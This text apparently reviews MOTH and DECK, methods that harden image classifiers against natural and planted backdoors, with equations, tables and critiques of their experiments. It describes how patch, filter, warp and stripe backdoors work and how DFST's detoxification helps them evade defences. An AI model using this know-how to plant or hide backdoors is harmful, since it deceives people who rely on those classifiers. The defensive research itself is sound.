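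| GTSRB, NiN | 56.93, 117.30 | 95.28%, 95.55% | 74 | 1,684 |

MOTH and training on all pairs produced similar gains for most of the models, but the paper's description of the gains as similar doesn't hold for GTSRB, which has the most classes. There, training on all pairs took 28 hours but reached an average distance of 167.42, well above MOTH's 117.30. On the ResNet20 model, training one direction at a time reduced the gain from 109% to 79%, which supports training both directions together.

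Ordinary adversarial training also increases the distance between classes. On the same ResNet20 architecture, it produced an average distance of 209.59, almost twice MOTH's, but clean accuracy was only 74.87%. Adding MOTH raised the distance to 270.57 and lowered accuracy by less than one more percentage point. On SVHN and GTSRB, MOTH alone gave larger distances and better accuracy than adversarial training.

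MOTH trains against the same kind of search used to evaluate it, so Tao and colleagues also measured one CIFAR-10 model with ABS, a different search method whose triggers either replace a pixel completely or leave it unchanged. The average distance rose from 166.12 to 490.25. This suggests that the gain is not specific to the Neural Cleanse search, although they tested only one model this way.

### Effect on injected backdoors and false alarms

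A planted patch brings two classes close together, so a method that pushes all pairs of classes apart should remove its effect without identifying it. Tao and colleagues tested this on 59 backdoored models from TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors. The triggers were polygons that worked on one victim class. Using 5% of the training data, MOTH reduced the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 1%, compared with 26.75% for the best of three other methods. MOTH lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.2%.

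Neural Cleanse removed only 7 of the 59 backdoors. The smallest trigger it finds may belong to a natural backdoor instead of the planted one.

Hardening also helped the competition's top scanner tell clean models from poisoned ones. The scanner had wrongly flagged 32 clean models. After MOTH hardened them, the scanner flagged only six, and it still caught every poisoned model it had caught before. In one of the six, two road signs differed by a single arrow. Hardening more than doubled the distance between them, but that distance was still no larger than a typical planted trigger. The test hardened only models already known to be clean, which a user of the scanner could not do. Tao and colleagues instead propose that publishers harden their models and state the class distances, so that any later poisoning would stand out.

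Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested MOTH independently on CIFAR-10 in *BaDExpert*. MOTH reduced the success of four patch attacks to between 0.7% and 3.1%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points on average, a larger drop than in the original experiments. An attack whose trigger differs from image to image still succeeded 56.9% of the time. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that, on a digit classifier, a backdoor designed to evade defences still worked more than 94% of the time after MOTH was applied.

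### Why counting pixels fails for pervasive triggers

MOTH measures distance roughly by counting changed pixels, which suits patches. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues point out that this count is not useful for a trigger that changes every pixel. On a 32 × 32 image, a filter that darkens each pixel slightly and one that makes the image almost black both change 1,024 pixels. The count is already at its maximum, so training cannot increase it.

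The mask total is somewhat better than a plain count because it distinguishes a faint Blend pattern from a strong one. But the search cannot reproduce a colour filter or a warp, so it finds a patch instead. Training then enlarges that patch, while the filter may work as well as before. On the ResNet20 model in the table, MOTH doubled the patch distance, but a distance based on image features rose only from 22.62 to 25.92.

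Tao and colleagues had already tried a different measure for filters in the MOTH paper. It describes a filter by the average brightness $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ that it gives to each colour channel:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\,\sigma + \mu$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the values for the original image. The size of the trigger is then the difference between $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and their averages over the clean images. Of 28 models with filter backdoors, standard MOTH left five exploitable, while this version brought attack success close to zero in 27 and to about 10% in the other. However, the formula only covers changes of colour and contrast. A slight warp moves pixels around without changing their average or spread much, so this measure would put its size near zero.

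## DECK: generating pervasive triggers with an encoder and a decoder

DECK, which Tao and colleagues published in June 2022, first uses MOTH's formula for filters. It then changes the image's features with a transformation layer to cover warps and other triggers that the formula cannot express.

### One image through the pipeline

Suppose a defender is looking for a trigger that makes a classifier label fish as birds. A photograph $x$ of a fish goes through four steps before it reaches the subject model:

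$$x' = \frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\,\sigma_b+\mu_b,\qquad a'=\mathrm{Enc}(x'),\qquad a''=\Psi(a'),\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{Dec}(a'')$$

The first step normalizes each image by replacing the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of each colour channel with $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$, which are the same for every image and which the search can adjust. Without this step, a trigger that adds 60 to the red channel would suit an image whose red values are near 10, but would push values near 200 past the maximum of 255. Giving all images the same mean and standard deviation in each channel makes it easier to find one change that suits them all.

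The encoder then turns the image into a stack of feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly a feature, such as an edge or a colour, is present at each position. The encoder consists of the early layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The transformation layer $\Psi$ alters the feature maps, and the decoder turns the result into a new image $\hat{x}$.

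Finally, the subject model classifies $\hat{x}$. If the output is not "bird", gradient descent adjusts $\mu_b$, $\sigma_b$ and the weights of $\Psi$. The search uses many fish photographs at once because the trigger has to work on most of them.

A trigger found this way made a normally trained ImageNet model label 96% of the fish in the validation set as birds. The fish were still recognisable, but the colour tones of the pictures had shifted towards those of the bird photographs. Tao and colleagues infer that the model relies too heavily on colour to recognise birds.

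Tao and colleagues train a single decoder on ImageNet and use it for every subject model. If the subject model's own feature layers served as the encoder, each new subject model would need its own decoder. Training one would take the model's original training set, and DECK assumes that the defender has only 5% of it. They train the shared decoder only on clean images, so it cannot have learned in advance what a particular attack looks like. Each new trigger requires training only the normalization values and the transformation layer.

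### How the decoder fills in lost values

To train the decoder, Tao and colleagues encode a clean photograph, decode it without any transformation and reduce the mean squared error between the result and the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained decoders for a fixed encoder in the same way in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015). They point out that the ideal decoder under this measure outputs the average of all images that could have produced the given features. This average is blurred if the features leave a detail undetermined.

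Pooling is one reason why details go missing. It divides a feature map into blocks of 2 × 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each block. The decoder receives this one value and has to fill four positions. Tao and colleagues compare four ways of doing so:

- Zero, the scheme of Dosovitskiy and Brox, puts the value in the top left corner and zeros in the other three positions.
- Nearest copies the value into all four positions. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes it as a remedy for the checkerboard patterns that decoders often leave in images.
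- SWWAE records where the largest value was during pooling, returns it to that position and fills the rest with zeros.
- DECK's own scheme puts the value in the top left corner and fills the other positions with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation comes from the encoder's activations at the corresponding layer.

The decoder then applies a convolution to the filled block. Let $\hat{y}$ be the value that survived pooling, and let $k_0,\dots,k_3$ be the weights of a 2 × 2 kernel. The Zero scheme produces the four outputs $k_0\hat{y}$, $k_1\hat{y}$, $k_2\hat{y}$ and $k_3\hat{y}$. With kernel weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, a value of 4 becomes 4, 2, 2 and 1. A value of 8 becomes 8, 4, 4 and 2, so the proportions are the same in every image. Nearest has different proportions, but they are fixed too. With DECK's random numbers $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\varepsilon_3$,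 the outputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{x}_0 &= k_0\hat{y}\\
\hat{x}_1 &= k_1\hat{y}+k_0\varepsilon_1\\
\hat{x}_2 &= k_2\hat{y}+k_0\varepsilon_2\\
\hat{x}_3 &= k_3\hat{y}+k_2\varepsilon_1+k_1\varepsilon_2+k_0\varepsilon_3
\end{aligned}$$

If the random numbers happen to be 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the value of 4 becomes 4, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.15.

Tao and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. The first is that it breaks the fixed proportions, which the original values did not have, and so lets the decoder express more varied images. This is not entirely convincing, because the random numbers contain no information about the image and so cannot restore what pooling removed. A real decoder also sums the outputs of many channels with different kernels, and these sums need not have fixed proportions even under the Zero scheme. The second reason is that noise during training makes the decoder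 more robust, much as randomly switching off neurons does in other networks. This seems more plausible, and robustness should matter here because the decoder has to cope with altered features that it never saw in training.

SWWAE is usually the best of the older schemes at reproducing ordinary images. *Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders* (Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues, 2015) calls the values that pooling keeps the "what" and their positions the "where". In its reconstructions of handwritten digits, using the recorded positions gave clearly sharper results than copying each value into its whole block. In DECK, however, the positions are recorded before the transformation layer changes the features, so they may no longer suit the new values.

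*A Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoder with Pooling* (2017) suggests a further problem. One of its networks, which used recorded positions, reproduced handwritten digits almost perfectly, but that network's compressed codes were the least useful of those compared. A digit is nearly black and white, so a decoder can redraw it by putting white at the recorded positions, whatever the values are. If DECK's decoder relied on positions to this extent, changes to the values would hardly show in the image. The effect is probably weaker for colour photographs, which contain more than outlines.

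Tao and colleagues also compared the decoders on a traffic-sign model with the sunrise backdoor (DFST). They generated triggered images with each scheme and compared the subject model's internal feature maps. The maps for DECK's images looked much like those for the attacker's images, while those for the other three schemes were visibly different. They show only two feature maps, so the comparison is mainly illustrative.

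### A separate kernel for each region

The simplest transformation layer would be an ordinary convolution, which slides the same kernels over the whole feature map. This works for a filter that changes every part of an image in the same way, but the Toaster filter turns the middle of a photograph dark orange and gives the surrounding area a lighter colour. When Tao and colleagues tried to reproduce it with an ordinary convolution, the colour change was the same everywhere.

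DECK therefore divides the feature maps into a grid of $z\times z$ regions and gives each region its own kernels:

$$r_{i,j} = U[i,j]\otimes a'[i,j]$$

Here $a'[i,j]$ is the part of the feature maps in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, $U[i,j]$ holds the kernels for that region, and $\otimes$ is convolution. The transformed regions $r_{i,j}$ return to their original places to form $a''$. For example, a 16 × 16 feature map with $z=4$ has sixteen regions of 4 × 4 positions. With this regional transformation, the generated images had the orange centre and the lighter surroundings.

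The grid makes the layer much larger. With 64 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, each region has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, and sixteen regions have almost 590,000. That is a lot of weights to fit in a search that may use only about a hundred images, so the losses have to rule out many transformations that would fool the model but make poor training samples. Different kernels in adjacent regions could also leave visible seams.

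### What a kernel can express

The transformation layer rests on a hypothesis about pervasive attacks: the change to a pixel depends on the original values of that pixel and its neighbours. Tao and colleagues support it with a calculation for a region of four pixels, $x_0$ and $x_1$ in the top row and $x_2$ and $x_3$ below. They simplify the encoder to one convolution with weights $w_0,\dots,w_3$, leave out activation functions and treat everything outside the region as zero. The features of the clean region are then

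$$\begin{aligned}
a_0 &= w_0x_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3\\
a_1 &= w_0x_1+w_2x_3\\
a_2 &= w_0x_2+w_1x_3\\
a_3 &= w_0x_3
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an attacker's trigger adds $\delta_i$ to each pixel $x_i$. The features of the triggered region follow from the same equations with $x_i+\delta_i$ in place of $x_i$. The defender wants to get these features by applying a kernel $u_0,\dots,u_3$ to the clean ones. The first transformed feature is $u_0a_0+u_1a_1+u_2a_2+u_3a_3$. Substituting the equations above and collecting the terms with the same encoder weight gives

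$$w_0(u_0x_0+u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3)+w_1(u_0x_1+u_2x_3)+w_2(u_0x_2+u_1x_3)+w_3(u_0x_3)$$

This is the equation for $a_0$ with a mixture of pixels in place of each single pixel. The other three features work out in the same way. If $w_0$ is not zero, the transformed features match the triggered ones exactly when each mixture equals $x_i+\delta_i$, which means that

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_0 &= (u_0-1)x_0+u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3\\
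\delta_1 &= (u_0-1)x_1+u_2x_3\\
\delta_2 &= (u_0-1)x_2+u_1x_3\\
\delta_3 &= (u_0-1)x_3
\end{aligned}$$

For example, the kernel $u=(1.1,\,0.05,\,0,\,0)$ makes each pixel 10% brighter and adds 5% of the brightness of the pixel to its right. In a region with brightness values $x=(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, the top left pixel changes by 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.07. The top right pixel has no right-hand neighbour in the region, so it changes by only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The full change is $\delta=(0.07,\,0.04,\,0.04,\,0.02)$. The same kernel would change another photograph by different amounts.

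The equations can also represent small shifts. With $u=(0,1,0,0)$, $\delta_0$ equals $x_1-x_0$, so the top left pixel takes the value of the pixel to its right. A gentle warp moves nearby pixels by almost the same amount, so a grid of regions with slightly different kernels could approximate the warp.

The encoder's weights do not appear in the result, so in this simplified setting, applying the kernel to the features has the same effect as applying it to the pixels. Tao and colleagues argue that pixel-level changes cannot imitate attacks such as DFST, but any advantage of working with features must come from parts that the calculation leaves out, such as the activation functions, the many channels and the trained decoder.

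### Fixed patterns and the SIG test

Tao and colleagues say the generator can model a wide range of pervasive attacks, including Blend and SIG. The equations do not support this for either attack. If a region is black, all four pixel values are zero, so every $\delta_i$ is zero whatever the kernel. SIG, however, adds the same stripes to a black region as to a grey one. Doubling a region's brightness doubles every $\delta_i$ but leaves the stripes unchanged. Blend with a mask value of 0.2 keeps 80% of each pixel, which a kernel with $u_0=0.8$ reproduces, but it also adds a fixed pattern, which no kernel can reproduce for every image.

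The complete pipeline is less restricted than the equations, because normalization can shift a whole colour channel by a constant and the activation functions are not linear. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is enough to produce stripes. In the version of SIG that the DECK experiments use, the brightness rises and falls by up to 20 levels, six times across the image. On an image 32 pixels wide, each light or dark stripe is less than three pixels wide.

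Tao and colleagues tested this on one CIFAR-10 classifier with a SIG backdoor. They compared DECK with ABS, an older method that imitates filters with a single layer of transformation. DECK's triggers had an attack success rate of 97%, compared with 39% for ABS. The mean squared error between the generated images and the attacker's images was 1,073 for DECK and 1,480 for ABS.

An error of 1,073 is large. The size of these numbers suggests that they are averages per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in which case DECK's images differ from the attacker's by about 33 brightness levels in a typical pixel. The formula of Barni and colleagues for the SIG pattern is

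$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

where $j$ is the column, $m$ the width of the image, $f$ the number of waves and $\Delta$ the strength. The average of its square is $\Delta^2/2$, or 200 for $\Delta=20$. The clean image itself therefore has an error of only about 200, far less than the image with DECK's trigger. Even with twice the strength, the figure would be 800. (Attackers do sometimes strengthen the pattern at test time, because Barni and colleagues found that this raises the success rate.)

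Some of DECK's error may come from the normalization step, which changes the brightness and contrast of the whole image even when the stripes are right. But the experiment provides no evidence that the generator reproduced the stripes.

The 97% success rate is also hard to interpret, because DECK's triggers succeeded about 80% of the time on a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with the same architecture and no injected backdoor. In the poisoned model, the search may have found a natural backdoor, or a different trigger that also activates the injected backdoor. Such a different trigger would still be useful to a defender, because MESA's results suggest that retraining may not need the exact trigger.

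### The loss terms

To keep the search from turning the fish into a picture of a real bird, DECK's loss combines one term for fooling the model with four that limit the changes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\big(0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{content}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{SSIM}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{smooth}+\mathcal{L}_{norm}\big)$$

The fixed numbers bring the terms to a similar scale. The weight $\alpha$ changes during the search to balance the success of the trigger against the quality of the images, much like the weight $\lambda$ in Neural Cleanse. The terms are as follows:

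- $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the subject model's prediction and the target class. It is small when the model confidently chooses the target class.
- $\mathcal{L}_{content}$ is the mean squared error between the encoder's features for $x$ and those for $\hat{x}$. It keeps the features of the generated image close to those of the original.
- $\mathcal{L}_{SSIM}$ compares the visible structure of the two images. SSIM stands for the structural similarity index.
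- $\mathcal{L}_{smooth}$ is the mean squared error between $\hat{x}$ and a copy in which each pixel is the average of its neighbourhood, for instance a 3 × 3 block. It discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
- $\mathcal{L}_{norm}$ adds up the differences between $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ and the average mean and standard deviation of the clean images, averaged over the colour channels. It stops the normalization step from making every image unusually dark, bright or colourful.

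The equation for the SSIM term in the *DECK* paper contains a mistake. It sets $\mathcal{L}_{SSIM}$ equal to the similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and lower for images that differ. Since the search minimises the loss, the printed term would reward images that look unlike the original. The surrounding text describes the opposite purpose, so the term must measure dissimilarity. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) use $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ as the loss in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*.

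For each pixel, SSIM compares the surrounding areas in the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\hat\mu+C_1}{\mu^2+\hat\mu^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2s+C_2}{\sigma^2+\hat\sigma^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the average brightness of the area in the original and generated images, $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations, and $s$ is the covariance, which measures whether the two areas are light and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants.

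Suppose a trigger adds 20 to every pixel in an area, raising its average brightness from 100 to 120. The standard deviations and the covariance stay the same, so the second factor is 1. Ignoring the constant, the first is 2 × 100 × 120 / (100² + 120²), or about 0.98. A clearly visible change in brightness therefore lowers the similarity score very little.

Zhao and colleagues consider this insensitivity a drawback in image restoration, where it can leave colours dull or shifted. It helps DECK, because the search can recolour a photograph almost freely, as a filter does, but incurs a large penalty for erasing the outline of the fish. None of the terms directly checks whether a person would recognise the fish. DECK instead uses similar features and structure as a proxy for an unchanged label.

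### Measuring class distance in features

In MOTH, Tao and colleagues had measured the distance between two classes by adding up the mask values of the smallest patch trigger. DECK measures how far the trigger moves the features instead:

$$d_{a\to b}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\,\mathrm{Enc}(\hat{x})\big)$$

$S$ is a set of validation images of class $a$, and $\hat{x}$ is the triggered version of $x$. The rest of the procedure follows MOTH, with 100 images, a success rate of 90% and the smallest result of three searches, though each search here runs for 300 passes. Unlike a pixel count, this measure distinguishes a strong filter from a faint one, and it can also detect a warp.

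One fish in the ImageNet example had a distance of 19.97 from its triggered version. Tao and colleagues also measured two ImageNet models that an attacker had backdoored with the Gotham and Nashville filters. Most of those distances were similar to or larger than the distances for natural triggers in the clean model. A small distance therefore does not show that somebody tampered with a model.

The decoder does not reproduce images perfectly, and normalization changes them too, so the distance would be above zero even if the transformation layer altered nothing. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

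As in MOTH, the result is only an upper bound, and some evidence suggests that the search misses smaller triggers. Tao and colleagues measured two normally trained models again with triggers limited to simple filters. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 39.04 with filters and 22.62 with DECK, as expected if DECK can choose from a wider range of triggers. On SVHN, it was 23.30 with filters and 36.40 with DECK. If both measurements use the same features, DECK's search missed triggers that a much simpler method found, even though its generator should be able to imitate a filter.

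One possible reason is that the search does not minimise this distance directly. The distance is the same quantity as the content loss, which is only one of the four terms that limit the changes.

### Which parts matter

Tao and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They used each version to harden the same CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet20, and measured the relative increase in class distance, averaged over all pairs of classes.

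| Version | Average distance | Gain | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 22.62 | – | 91.52% |
| Complete DECK | 34.60 | 52.66% | 90.31% |
| Zero scheme in the decoder | 30.92 | 36.30% | 89.83% |
| SWWAE scheme in the decoder | 23.75 | 4.63% | 90.97% |
| Nearest scheme in the decoder | 23.35 | 3.52% | 90.32% |
| Features from a deeper layer | 24.93 | 10.34% | 90.81% |
| No content loss | 33.42 | 46.48% | 90.13% |
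| No SSIM loss | 29.15 | 27.91% | 90.36% |
| No normalization loss | 30.10 | 32.38% | 90.27% |
| No smoothness loss | 33.64 | 47.54% | 90.13% |

The choice of decoder makes the largest difference. With Nearest, the classifier lost as much accuracy as with the complete system but gained almost no distance. The explanation about fixed proportions does not fit the table very well, because Zero and Nearest both produce fixed proportions, yet the gain in distance is ten times as large with Zero. Something else about copying a value into all four positions must hurt, perhaps that it blurs the image.

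DECK normally takes its features from the encoder's first pooling layer. Moving to the second reduced the gain to 10.34%. Tao and colleagues explain that the decoder then has to fill in missing values more often and makes more errors. Dosovitskiy and Brox similarly found that reconstructions from deeper layers lost more fine detail. A trigger is only useful for training if the decoder can turn it into a good image, even though deeper features are more abstract and might seem better suited to imitating a style.

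The SSIM loss matters most, followed by the normalization loss. Tao and colleagues argue that without the SSIM term, the generated images differ so much from real ones that the classifier cannot learn the right features from them. The content and smoothness losses each add only five or six percentage points. These results are for a single classifier and don't show how much they vary between runs, so such small differences may not mean much.

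The comparison probably also favours the complete system. All versions start from the same distance of 22.62, which suggests that the complete generator was used to measure every version. If so, only the classifier hardened with complete DECK was trained against the same search used to test it.

The table does not include a version with a single set of kernels for the whole image, so it is unclear how much the grid adds to the 52.66% gain. The main evidence for the regional transformation is therefore the pictures of the Toaster filter.

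## DECK: training classifiers on the generated samples

A trigger from DECK's generator is specific to one pair of classes and one state of the classifier. Each update to the classifier can stop old triggers from working and make new ones possible, so Tao and colleagues run the generator repeatedly during training. They use MOTH's training loop but replace its patch search with the encoder, transformation layer and decoder.

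### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Choose two classes, $a$ and $b$, with MOTH's schedule.
2. Keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the normalization values and the transformation layer until the classifier labels most decoded images of $a$ as $b$. As in MOTH, do the same from $b$ to $a$.
3. Mix the decoded images with clean ones and give all of them their correct labels.
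4. Update the classifier's weights on this batch and return to step 1.

MOTH stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount, and DECK follows the same procedure.

Written as an optimization problem, the loop trains the classifier's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\sum_{a\neq b}\mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\big[\ell(f_\theta(g_{a\to b}(x)),a)\big]$$

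where each trigger is itself the result of a search against the current weights:

$$g_{a\to b}=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\big[\ell(f_\theta(g(x)),b)\big]+\alpha R(g)$$

$G$ contains every transformation that the generator can produce, and $R$ stands for the four loss terms that limit the changes. Suppose the classifier gives a decoded image of a fish a probability of 0.90 for "bird" and 0.05 for "fish". The search loss is then −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, so the search has nearly finished. The classifier's loss on the same image is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which leads to a large correction.

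This is similar to the min–max problem of adversarial training. In a true min–max problem, the search would maximise the same loss that training minimises, and it could target any wrong class. DECK's search instead targets one particular wrong class, because the purpose is to move the boundary between two given classes.

In the MOTH paper, Tao and colleagues state the underlying goal differently, as the classifier with the highest accuracy and the largest total distance between classes. With DECK's measure of distance, the second half of that goal is

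$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{a\neq b}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\big[\mathrm{MSE}(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\mathrm{Enc}(g(x)))\big]$$

where $g$ ranges over the triggers that turn $a$ into $b$. They note that this is hard to use as a loss function, since computing it once requires a search for every pair. The loop never increases a distance directly. It teaches the classifier to resist the triggers it has just met, in the hope that the next search will have to change the features more. Whether distances actually grow is therefore a question for experiments.

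DECK assumes that 5% of the training data is available, which is 2,400 images for CIFAR-10. For STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it is only 250 images, or about 25 per class, and these must be used both to find triggers and to retrain the classifier.

### Hardening clean models

Tao and colleagues first hardened normally trained models without injected backdoors. The gains in the table are averages of the relative increase for each pair of classes, so they differ somewhat from the increase in the average distance.

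| Dataset and model | Average distance, before and after DECK | Gain with DECK | Gain with MOTH | Clean accuracy, before and after DECK | Minutes to harden with DECK, and to train originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 22.62, 34.60 | 52.66% | 14.04% | 91.52%, 90.31% | 16.7, 56.8 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 21.18, 25.95 | 22.86% | 10.04% | 88.09%, 86.35% | 21.0, 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 27.60, 37.88 | 39.72% | −2.09% | 92.30%, 90.88% | 19.0, 68.4 |
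| SVHN, NiN | 23.43, 37.55 | 61.47% | 0.54% | 95.61%, 94.08% | 18.3, 10.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 36.40, 87.20 | 142.73% | −23.90% | 95.15%, 93.84% | 29.2, 26.7 |
| Average | 26.24, 44.64 | 63.89% | −0.27% | 92.53%, 91.09% | 21.9, 46.1 |

The last model strongly affects the average, and without it the mean gain is about 44%. Longer training does not explain the gains. When Tao and colleagues trained the ResNet20 model in the ordinary way for 250 and 300 passes, its distance rose only to 24.46 and 24.63.

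Patch distance was also a poor guide to pervasive triggers for the SVHN ResNet32 model. MOTH nearly tripled the model's patch distance, but its feature distance fell by almost a quarter. Tao and colleagues suspect that patch searches on house numbers tend to find triggers of very few pixels, so the model learns little about changes to the whole image. That may be right, but it better explains why feature distance would fail to rise than why it fell.

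On average, hardening takes less than half as long as the original training. However, it took longer than training for both SVHN models, and one GTSRB model took 46 minutes to harden but less than 5 to train. These times exclude training the decoder, which happens only once. The GTSRB model also had one of the weakest results, a gain of 16%. Across that model and three others on CIFAR-10 and LISA, the mean gain was 57% and clean accuracy fell by 0.31 percentage points.

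*DECK* reports no loss of robustness, measured as the share of adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly. The five models in the table are weak evidence for this, because their average robustness was only 1.42% before hardening, which left little room for a drop. It was 1.90% afterwards.

On five adversarially trained models, which provide a better test, the average distance rose from 38.12 to 49.58, a gain of 33%. Accuracy fell from 81.88% to 81.57% and robustness from 47.00% to 46.64%. Retraining the same models on a Neural Cleanse trigger reduced their average distance and lowered their robustness by more than four points.

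DECK can also increase distance more than adversarial training does. After hardening, three of the normally trained models had larger distances than adversarially trained models of the same design. The three averaged 91.68% accuracy, compared with 81.27% for the adversarially trained models.

The natural trigger that made a classifier label 96% of fish as birds allows a similar comparison on larger photographs. For one of those fish, the trigger's distance was 19.97 in the normally trained model, 22.85 after training against universal perturbations, 36.24 after adversarial training and 61.57 after DECK. These figures cover only one photograph and one of ImageNet's almost one million ordered pairs of classes. Tao and colleagues give no average distance for any ImageNet model.

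DECK reports results for ten clean models from the TrojAI competition, whose images are synthetic street scenes with traffic signs. The organisers had already trained these models adversarially. DECK increased the average distance from 4.01 to 6.93, a gain of 89%, compared with 34% for MOTH, and no model lost more than 0.22 points of accuracy. The distances come from 20 random pairs per model, because measuring every pair would have taken days for a single model.

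### Measuring distance with a different search

All these distances come from DECK's own generator, which also produced the training samples. A classifier could learn to resist this generator's triggers and remain just as vulnerable to others.

Tao and colleagues therefore measured two of the models again with triggers limited to simple filters. For the SVHN ResNet32 model, DECK raised the average distance from 23.30 to 41.72, while MOTH reduced it to 11.20. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 model, DECK raised it from 39.04 to 58.14, and MOTH raised it to 42.78. DECK's improvement thus also holds under a search that it did not use.

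On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose by 49%, but the mean gain per pair was only 20.42%. This gap is possible only if pairs that were already far apart had larger percentage gains than pairs that were close together. An attacker can choose the closest pair, so an average over all pairs probably overstates the protection.

The filter check also partly overlaps with the training. DECK's normalization step changes the average and spread of each colour channel, which is most of what a simple filter does, so the hardened models had already trained on similar changes. A test with warps would have been more demanding.

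Patches lie outside DECK's stated scope, and it provides little protection against them. On the ResNet20 model, DECK raised MOTH's measure of patch distance from 53.49 to 64.29, while MOTH raised it to 109.70. Tao and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, where robustness to perturbations measured in one way does not guarantee robustness to those measured in another. They recommend MOTH for patches and call the two methods complementary, but they did not test a model hardened with both. Since MOTH reduced the feature distance of several models, running one method after the other might undo part of the first one's gain.

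### Removing injected backdoors

For the second set of experiments, Tao and colleagues used 50 models with injected backdoors. They trained or downloaded 16 that had been attacked with DFST, Blend, SIG, WaNet or the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. The other 34 came from TrojAI and had filter backdoors.

They compared DECK with several defences, of which three need explaining:

- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images. This copy then acts as a teacher: NAD trains the original model until its internal features resemble the teacher's.
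- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) makes small changes to the weights of neurons to raise the loss on clean images. Neurons involved in a backdoor tend to be especially sensitive to such changes, and ANP removes them.
- ABS raises the activation of individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects on the output. It uses the suspicious neurons to search for a trigger. Tao and colleagues then retrained the model on images with that trigger and correct labels.

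The table separates DFST from the other four attacks. Each group's average is calculated from the paper's per-model results and overall averages.

| Defence | Attack success left, DFST (8 models) | Attack success left, other four attacks (8 models) | All 16 models | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Filter backdoors removed (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECK | 7.5% | 2.3% | 4.90% | 1.8 | 34 |
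| NAD | 57.3% | 4.8% | 31.03% | 2.8 | 21 |
| MOTH | 57.3% | 6.1% | 31.68% | 2.4 | 28 |
| ABS | 59.3% | 23.4% | 41.38% | 2.3 | 15 |
| ANP | 81.4% | 10.5% | 45.96% | 4.3 | 15 |

Before any defence, the attack success rate averaged 97.16% across the 16 models. Fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced it to 67.13%, so a little more training does not remove most of these backdoors.

The abstract of *DECK* gives a lower figure, a reduction from 99.06% to 1.94%, which is the average over all 50 models. The 34 filter models ended at 0.55% and the other 16 at 4.90%. Filters are probably the easiest triggers for DECK because of the normalization step. If each of the six attacks is weighted equally, the average is about 3.0%.

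Most of DECK's lead over NAD and MOTH comes from DFST. On the other eight models the difference is only a few percentage points, and DECK is sometimes slightly behind. For example, WaNet on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.11% with ANP, 0.62% with MOTH and 0.64% with DECK.

DECK's removal of the WaNet backdoor is weak evidence that its generator can produce warps, because MOTH, which trains on patches and cannot produce a warp, removed the backdoor equally well. Clean fine-tuning left attack success at 80.71%, so the patches must have had an effect that clean images did not. Training on many different triggers may weaken superficial features in general, including the one that the backdoor relies on. The SIG results fit this explanation. DECK reduced the striped trigger's attack success to 3.97% on CIFAR-10 and 0.46% on SVHN, although there is no good evidence that its generator can draw the stripes.

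DFST is the hardest attack for all the defences in the table except ABS, which did even worse on SIG. After the poisoning, the attacker runs one or three rounds of Cheng and colleagues' "detoxification", which here teaches the model to ignore the simpler triggers that ABS finds. Detoxification also leaves fewer of the compromised neurons that ANP and similar methods depend on. With DECK, attack success on the eight models ended between 2.00% and 14.22%. The worst result was on a ResNet32 model for CIFAR-10, where attack success fell from 97.60% to 14.22%. ANP came fairly close on that model, lowering attack success to 20.67%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 89.95% to 83.34%.

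More rounds of detoxification did not consistently make DECK's task harder. The ResNet32 model for CIFAR-10 kept 14.22% after one round and 12.22% after three, whereas the VGG13 model for STL-10 rose from 5.89% to 12.33%. But the attacker in these tests detoxified the model against ABS, not DECK's generator.

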